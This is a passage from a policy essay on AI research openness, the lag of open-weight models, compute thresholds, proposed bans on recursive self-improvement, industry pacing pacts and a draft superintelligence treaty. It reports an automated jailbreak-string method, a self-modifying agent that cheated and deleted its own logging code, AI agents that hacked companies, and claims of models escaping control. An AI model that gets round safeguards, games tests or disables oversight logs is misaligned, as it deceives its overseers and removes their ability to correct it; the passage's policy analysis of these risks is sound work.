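Bostrom also sees a political benefit in openness, because a close race makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise advanced AI. Openness could have the opposite effect if chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing. A small group could then supply that idea and win, without having to rediscover everything else as it would in a closed field.

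Openness has mixed effects on safety too. Developers who build on the same code may all copy the same flaw, but outsiders are more likely to notice it. Bostrom points out that developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on what it can do.

He thought early openness might do little harm if advanced AI was far off, because the information would have spread by the critical stage anyway. That was a good argument in 2017 for publishing almost everything, but it is much weaker for a method found now, when full automation of AI research may be only a few years away.

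### Who can use a published method

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether a publication helps people who would misuse a technology more than it helps people who would prevent misuse. The answer varies by field. When someone reports a software flaw, the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, however, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

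Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They leave out its other benefits, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish. Since then, AI has weakened even the security case for disclosing software flaws. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

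A publication most helps people who can use the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. For a training method that saves compute only at large scale, these are probably well-funded companies some months behind the leader. A hobbyist can't afford to use the method, and the leader may already have it. Releasing code also helps less expert developers, and releasing trained model weights helps people who can't pay for training. An improved coding agent that runs on a rented model could help almost anyone.

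Most developers who would use such a method mean no harm, so the usual language of attack and defence fits poorly. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework also covers negligent users, but in that case the main remedy is to repair the technology itself. Suppose an evolved training method halves the cost of a model but also makes the model more likely to cheat on tests. Publishing the method would spread the fault, but it would also let other researchers find and fix it. Secrecy makes more sense if the method works as intended, because then the danger is the speed of progress and outsiders have nothing to repair.

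Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do, and set aside the common argument that withholding is pointless because someone else will publish soon. Suppose one company withholds a method that each of its ten rivals would take 30 months on average to find, with discoveries coming at random. The first rival will find it after three months on average. If that rival publishes, the company's secrecy has delayed publication by three months. If all the rivals keep quiet too and nothing leaks, each still needs 30 months on average. A shared norm can therefore cause a much longer delay than one cautious company can, provided that nearly everyone follows it.

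### How quickly others catch up

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how long secrecy preserves a lead. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. That lag equaled eight points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures from a different index. It compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score. On 3 December, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

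The lag is longer for some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. A separate Epoch AI comparison found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
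| Open and closed models, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier, Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo and the closed frontier, Raschka | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Open and closed models in cybersecurity, Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese and American models, Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |

These figures probably understate the lag. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though faults at the companies hosting the open models may have exaggerated the difference. An open model can also match a closed model's score without being as useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching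 Up?*, write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that earn Anthropic its money.

DeepSeek's R1 is still the best recent test of how long a secret method lasts. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI described the general idea but not the training recipe. R1 came out 130 days later with downloadable weights and a paper explaining how DeepSeek had trained it. Secrecy therefore gave OpenAI about four months before a recipe was available to everyone.

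Having less compute slows followers less than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made GLM 5.3, the model in Barry's comparison. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but the difference in compute would still be big even if the estimate were far off.

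A lag in capability can differ from the time a method takes to spread. A follower may learn the method early and then spend months on training, or copy a model's abilities from its outputs without learning how its developer achieved them. Some methods also spread much faster, as the six-day rebuild of AlphaEvolve showed. A reasonable guess is that keeping a costly training method secret delays followers by three to seven months. That might be enough for a serious round of safety tests, if the company uses the time for them instead of for the next model.

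### What scientists lose

Secrecy can leave a result in dispute for years. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could lay out parts of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts, and that Google had used it to design its own AI chips, called TPUs. This was one of the best-known claims that AI was improving AI hardware. In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method on public designs and found that older techniques generally did better. Google replied that the team had skipped an important stage of training and used too little compute. Outsiders couldn't settle the argument by repeating the original experiment because the TPU designs behind the strongest results were private.

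Research that relies on a closed model can also become impossible to repeat. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, its programming model. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used it. OpenAI then kept Codex available to researchers, but the papers' reproducibility had depended on that decision.

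Safety researchers also need access to models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found a way to automatically generate strings of text that made language models answer harmful requests. The search required the internal calculations of open models, but the strings also worked on closed ones, including ChatGPT. If only closed models had been available, the team could not have run that search, and the companies might have learned of the weakness later, from someone exploiting it.

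For automated research, the missing information is often more basic. IFP says people outside the companies still poorly understand how progress depends on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, one of the main sources of recent gains. They may not hear about failures either. Academics who study containment need cases like the Hugging Face break-in, but IFP notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose it.

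Universities have fallen behind industry in AI for other reasons too. In *Science* in 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new doctoral graduates in AI went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. High pay and expensive chips explain much of this, and publishing a training recipe wouldn't give a university the chips to use it. But when companies also stop publishing, professors who lack the chips to build the best systems can no longer teach how those systems work either.

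The same figures show how few organisations hold the knowledge. Bostrom argued that closed development gives large groups an advantage out of proportion to their size, because each group must make every discovery itself. IFP warns that if automated research widens the gap between a company's internal and public models, the company could gain great economic power or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. A government seeking independent advice might find that most of the qualified people work for that company.

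Downloadable models undo only part of the harm that secrecy does to science. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights, which people can run and modify, from open source, which also includes the data and code they need to replicate the training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe. Some smaller projects, including the research institute Ai2's OLMo models and a national model built by a Swiss public consortium, do publish everything. Universities can use these models to study how training works, but not to study what happens only at the frontier.

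### Measurements without recipes

IFP's proposal to restore openness about the science of AI would address some of these losses. It covers internal models' performance, compute use, the sources of progress, the tasks that companies delegate to AI and how often people review them. It also covers risk management, incidents and the documents that specify how a model should behave.

Bostrom's analysis gives some support to this approach because he judges each kind of openness separately. He considers openness about safety techniques plainly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare and lets governments see when to intervene, but it may also intensify the race. Openness about code and algorithms tightens competition the most.

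In practice, the boundary between a measurement and a recipe is a matter of degree.

| What a company shares | What outsiders can judge | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of overall progress | Whether development is accelerating | Little beyond what product launches show |
| Total compute saved by better methods | How much software contributes | Evidence that better methods exist |
| The same saving, divided by source | Which parts of the work AI is speeding up | A hint about where to look |
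| Curves showing how results improve with compute | Whether small experiments predict large ones | Help in planning its own training |
| The method and its scoring program | Whether the method works and has hidden flaws | The method itself |

IFP would publish some of the information in the fourth row, including how best to divide compute among kinds of training. Leading companies may already know the general trends, as IFP argues, but a company six months behind could save a lot of money by learning how a leader divides its training budget.

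Policymakers could learn a lot from two yearly figures, the total efficiency gain from better methods and the gain from methods found by AI. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of three in a year, and methods found by AI account for a factor of 1.5. Efficiency gains multiply, so AI's share is log 1.5 / log 3, or 37%. If the share rises to 80% the next year while the total stays at three, AI has taken over work from people without speeding up progress. If the total also rises to six, progress has accelerated. A company could publish both figures without describing any method, although an auditor would have to check which discoveries it credited to AI.

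Even a total can reveal something, since rivals would infer from a sudden doubling that a large improvement exists. Combining several companies' figures hides less than it seems, because in a group of three, each company can subtract its own number to get the combined figure for the other two. Delaying publication is more useful, because many rivals would have caught up after six months anyway, so the company would lose little by publishing then.

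But six months is too long to wait for a warning if AI research is accelerating quickly. Under the standardised reporting that Chan and colleagues propose, governments and auditors could receive the figures immediately while the public waits. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, similarly separates public from confidential reporting. According to Fist and colleagues, developers would publish their safety frameworks and send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Adding the two efficiency totals to those summaries would be a modest change. Scientists outside government would still need the delayed public version to test theories of how AI progress works.

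### How compute rules affect openness

Rules about compute can restrict science even if they don't cover publication. Their effect on universities depends mostly on the compute threshold at which they apply. At $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 4×10^14 operations a second, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which few universities could pay. A run of 10^23 FLOP, which the European Union treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose, costs about $140,000, which a well-funded group could manage.

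The EU AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research and waives most of the documentation for many open models. But a university that releases a model for general use may still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If this took $75,000 of staff time, it would add half a percent to the cost of the $14 million run and more than 50 percent to the cost of the university's run. Template documents, or a public office that helps academic groups complete them, would reduce this burden without weakening the rule for companies.

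Open-weight models face greater pressure. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train, which is below AB 1's proposed threshold of 10^25. A successor trained with twice as much compute would exceed the threshold, and its developer would then face duties written with closed models in mind. Anthropic was able to switch off its own models in June, but a developer can't switch off copies that have been downloaded.

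A shutdown duty could therefore amount to a ban on releasing the weights of any covered model. Mozilla reports that Washington debated an explicit ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, but a state could reach a similar result by accident. California nearly did in 2024. Open-model developers objected that SB 1047 would make them responsible for shutting down copies they could not reach, and legislators limited the duty to models under the developer's control. Similar wording in AB 1 would keep open release legal, but no one could recall a dangerous model after people had downloaded it.

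## Moratoria, company agreements and treaties

A moratorium suspends an activity, whereas a cap like the one in SB 27 only reduces it. In the autumn and early winter of 2026, American politicians proposed three bans. Two would stop AI from improving itself, and the third would forbid superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task.

### Three proposed bans

California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 11 on 7 December. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes it as a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement (RSI). Another of his bills would have outside evaluators continuously oversee AI development.

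Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has planned a federal ban with a licensing system. Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would create an agency to license the training and deployment of frontier models and put independent auditors in every frontier laboratory, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Khanna drew on talks with safety groups, including METR and MIRI.

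Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and set up a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

| Bill | What it would ban | When the ban would end | Reported penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 11 | Developing recursive self-improvement | It is temporary, but early reports give no end date | None | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |
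| Human Control Over AI Act | RSI, and any model that alters its own main goals or the controls that contain it and shut it down | When federal safeguards exist and the new agency approves the activity | Criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system | Still only planned on 29 September 2026 |
| Sanders bill | Superintelligence | Never | None | Unveiled on 23 September 2026 |

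The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence itself, so a company could presumably still automate its research as long as its models stayed below that level. But nobody can reliably predict how capable the next model will be, so a company might discover only after training that its model had exceeded the limit.

A ban on the process would apply earlier, but it could also cover trivial projects. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking a commercial AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could. The system did so from a single prompt, then improved the model when he asked. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that built it. A carelessly worded ban on AI that builds AI would outlaw this experiment.

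Khanna's clause on containment and shutdown controls gives inspectors something more definite to check, because a company can list those controls in advance. But in the summary that Stan reports, staff could go to prison for disabling logs, while the list of things a model may not change by itself doesn't include logs. The Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating agent deleted logging code without an employee's help, so perhaps neither provision would have covered it.

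The condition for ending the ban is harder to write than the ban itself. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. One member refused to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that AI would not take over the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that they had different scenarios in mind, with some expecting a stronger version of present AI and others imagining systems whose reasoning no human could follow. Khanna's bill would leave the decision to an agency, which would have to settle the same disagreement.

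Neither federal proposal can become law soon. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the next one begins on 3 January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his bill then and Khanna would have to introduce his. SB 11 has a full session ahead. Governor Newsom and his successor, Xavier Becerra, both support new AI rules, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), but that does not mean they endorse a moratorium. If SB 11 passed in 2027 as an ordinary bill, it would take effect in January 2028. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, quoted by Newsweek, thinks full RSI could begin in 2027. For the pause to take effect before 2028, SB 11 would need the same two-thirds vote as SB 27.

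AB 1 would let California's Office of Emergency Services suspend the training, use or release of a particular model, so the state may not need a general moratorium to stop a dangerous project. Microsoft also favours narrower measures, and has called for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research and legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. But officials must identify a dangerous project before they can stop it. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of losing control of models under development and failing to disclose this promptly.

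### When a rival faces the same choice

A ban in one state or country does not bind rivals elsewhere, and companies often argue that they must go ahead because someone else will. Conitzer tests this argument with a simple model in which two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start RSI. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage of *r* to each player.

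If the damage from two attempts adds up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the rival does. Both players therefore start if *r* is below 1, and each ends up with 1 − 2*r*. This leaves both better off than if nobody had started when *r* is below ½. When *r* is between ½ and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both end up worse off even though each made the best choice for itself. When *r* is above 1, starting hurts the player who starts, so neither needs an agreement to hold back.

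Two attempts may not do twice the damage of one, though. If RSI would either destroy everyone or prove harmless, a second attempt adds little danger to the first. Conitzer thinks the right model is probably between these extremes. For example, if *r* is 1.5 and a second attempt adds half as much damage as the first, then when both companies start, each suffers damage of 2.25 and gains 1, for a net payoff of −1.25. The table gives Company A's payoff first.

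| | B starts | B holds off |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −1.25, −1.25 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| A holds off | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A loses less by starting if B starts, but does best to hold off if B holds off. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. If *p* is the probability that B starts, starting gives A an average of −0.5 − 0.75*p* and holding off gives −1.5*p*, so A should start only if *p* is above two-thirds.

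In this case an agreement could work without fines if inspections convinced each company that the other was probably holding off. Such trust doesn't help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each company gains by starting whatever the other does. With *r* at 0.75 and additive damage, A gains 0.25 by starting even if it is certain that B won't, so only a penalty larger than 0.25 would stop it.

Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other may as well enjoy some too, since the house will burn down anyway if it is that flammable. This is strange behavior, but he suggests that people could drift into it by habit because their earlier, smaller candles did no harm. AI companies are similarly used to pushing ahead.

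The model leaves out the fear of falling behind. If being the only company without RSI lowers A's payoff by another 0.5, holding off while B starts gives −2, and A should start once *p* exceeds 40% instead of two-thirds. The players may also disagree about *r*. A company that puts the damage at 0.25 will start in all these versions, and Conitzer argues more broadly that nobody understands the risks well enough to prove such a company wrong.

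### Agreements between companies

The lawmakers who wrote the main state AI safety laws have asked companies to try an agreement without waiting for governments. Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, issued the call on 3 September, after reports of AI agents that hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. The group included Scott Wiener of California and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the first state to require outside safety auditors.

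State lawmakers proposed a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which AI companies would negotiate jointly and third parties would verify. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says the framework would pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. It would add to state, federal and international action rather than replace it.

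The companies would have to decide what to limit and how to measure it. If they agreed to use at most 20% of their compute for frontier research, a company that secretly used 26% would have 30% more research compute than an honest rival of the same size. If auditors could miss an excess of six percentage points, every company would have reason to suspect the others of cheating.

Verification is harder between competitors than between a company and a regulator, because each competitor wants evidence about its rivals but doesn't want to show them its own records. An auditor could examine all the records and report only whether each company had kept the agreement. The rivals would then have to trust the auditor's judgment, much as readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic had to. A company might rely on an auditor's judgment for a public assessment, but it would want better evidence before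 giving up months of progress. The agreement could help by requiring each member to deposit a large sum, which it would lose if the auditor found a violation.

American antitrust law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a promise between AI companies to hold back better products looks a lot like one. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court said the society should take such arguments to Congress.

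On 18 September 2026, two weeks after the lawmakers' call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The case looks weak if it depends on public statements alone, because plaintiffs since 2007 have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and the law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. A signed pacing framework, however, would give future plaintiffs proof of an agreement.

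Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reduce the legal risk of talks about testing methods, but it probably wouldn't protect a promise to delay products, because private plaintiffs could still sue. A law that ordered each company to slow down would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

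A pact between American companies would also leave out their foreign competitors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

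### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI presented their draft treaty at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They want to prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states.

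The draft would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in AB 1 and is below the compute used to train some existing public models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4×10^24 FLOP by Scher and colleagues' figures. The draft would let people keep using such models but would prohibit training new ones with that much compute.

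To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check how they were being used. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring. Scher and colleagues reject the cheaper option of tracking only new chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, because each superpower would assume that the other was hiding some chips.

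Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, with each chip performing 10^15 operations a second, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. The limit would therefore work reasonably well against a secret run at the prohibited scale, but it would do little to prevent an evolutionary search with an existing model. The same chips could complete the small search described earlier, which takes 10^20 FLOP, in under two hours, and the computation for a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine in little more than a day.

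If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then escalate to other means of disrupting the project. The draft also provides for export controls against states that do not join.

The restrictions would end when AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions include a safety research field with years of successes, agreement among experts that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. These are more specific than Khanna's condition, but governments would still have to decide when enough experts agreed.

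### A ban on research

The compute limits would not last unless research were also prohibited. Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 after about four years, and a developer could train it without approval. If the factor were 2.1, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, this would take about six years. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

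A sudden discovery would be worse, because it could give governments little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also find a method that doesn't depend on today's kind of AI and needs far less compute.

The draft would therefore forbid research that advances frontier AI or could endanger the verification methods. It would exempt safe AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars. Much evolutionary research would remain legal, including searches for new mathematical constructions, but a search for a better way to train general models would clearly advance frontier AI. The ban would probably also cover AlphaEvolve's faster routine for training Gemini, although engineers do similar work every day. A self-modifying agent is a harder case because its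 underlying model never changes. But the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on a test of programming skill, so an authority concerned with what AI can do would have good reason to include such agents in the ban.

The second part of the ban would cover ways to spread training over many small groups of chips or disguise it as ordinary use. It might also cover work needed for verification. IFP wants to pay researchers to defeat monitoring systems so that others can fix the weaknesses, and a treaty would have to exempt this work explicitly.

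Enforcement would focus mostly on the people with the skills for this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on secret projects. Inspectors would also check that each monitored training run used only methods from an approved list. An unknown algorithm in the training code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

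This last check is clever because inspectors don't have to find the search that produced the algorithm, but it applies only above 10^22 FLOP. In the earlier example, a company tested 10,000 ways of training a model, using 10^21 FLOP for each, so no single run would need approval. The whole search would take 2,000 chips about two months, so the company would have to use a monitored facility or hide the work in more than 120 groups of 16 chips. Inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing that, but very little chance of noticing a search that needed only one group.

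Automated AI research also makes monitoring researchers less effective. Ten people with capable agents may be able to do work that used to take hundreds, which leaves fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. In the United States, free-speech law would make it difficult to stop anyone from publishing the results.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and expect the restrictions in their proposed treaty to be somewhat broad within AI, even if they do little damage to other fields. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. The treaty could also fail because of a country that hasn't joined or a secret project in a member country. They accept that there is no political will for it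 yet, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Scher and colleagues' most important concession is that their draft treaty, which mainly controls training, is meant to take effect before anyone has built AI that can automate AI research. Once such AI exists, governments would also have to control how people use it, which the researchers say would require more invasive measures. They judged that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time of writing, and the politics they described were those of mid-2025. By August 2026, AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so a treaty signed now would probably need controls on use from the start.

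### What governments have said

No government has proposed anything this strict. In September 2026, heads of state called for control of frontier models, and Barrett reports that technology chief executives urged the United Nations to act. These calls are not binding.

Britain has a more definite plan. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to his office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would not slow anyone down by themselves, but they would make a sensible first stage for a treaty, and countries could agree to them without settling how dangerous RSI is.

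China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements matter because Scher and colleagues' plan depends on Chinese leaders seeing the danger as a threat to China too. But setting domestic standards is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Khanna's bill calls for the US administration to seek enforceable agreements with China, along with targeted export controls.

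### The case against bans

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. That depends on how much of the risk the halt removes and what people lose in the meantime. Suppose a ban lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, because most of the danger comes from developers who ignore it. In a population of 8 billion, that reduction would save an average of 80 million lives. But about 60 million people die each year. If better AI could have prevented 5% of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 3 million additional deaths, and a halt of more than 27 years would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

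These figures are invented, and they leave out future generations, whose loss would make extinction far worse. But they show why the length of a ban matters so much. By this calculation, a pause of a year or two would be easy to justify, while a halt of several decades would have to reduce the risk by more. The exemption for specialised AI would preserve some of the benefits, but not those that depend on more capable general models, such as AI scientists that could work on many diseases.

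Secret programmes are the best reason to doubt that a ban would reduce the risk much. The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s and then employed tens of thousands of people in a hidden weapons programme. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. That treaty had no inspectors, so the proposed one should do better. But its supporters also expect cheating to be noticed because so few researchers are qualified to do the work, and the Soviet case shows that a determined state can keep even a very large workforce quiet for years. A secret AI project would also lack outside critics, and its leaders would have strong reasons to hurry.

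A ban could also give governments too much power. They would keep lists of AI researchers, inspect private data centres and decide which projects were safe enough to continue. An administration could use a licensing agency like Khanna's to favour its friends, and critics already accuse the US government of using export controls to punish Anthropic. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could misuse the treaty's powers, and suggest limiting misuse through narrow authority, transparency and shared control between countries.

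They consider the alternative worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence could gain unmatched economic and military power, and perhaps ten people or fewer would control it. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, people would live under the surveillance until then to prevent something nobody could yet build. Even if it is close, shared control would offer little protection to a researcher whose own government runs the interviews, since the other members would be checking for forbidden research, not abuse.
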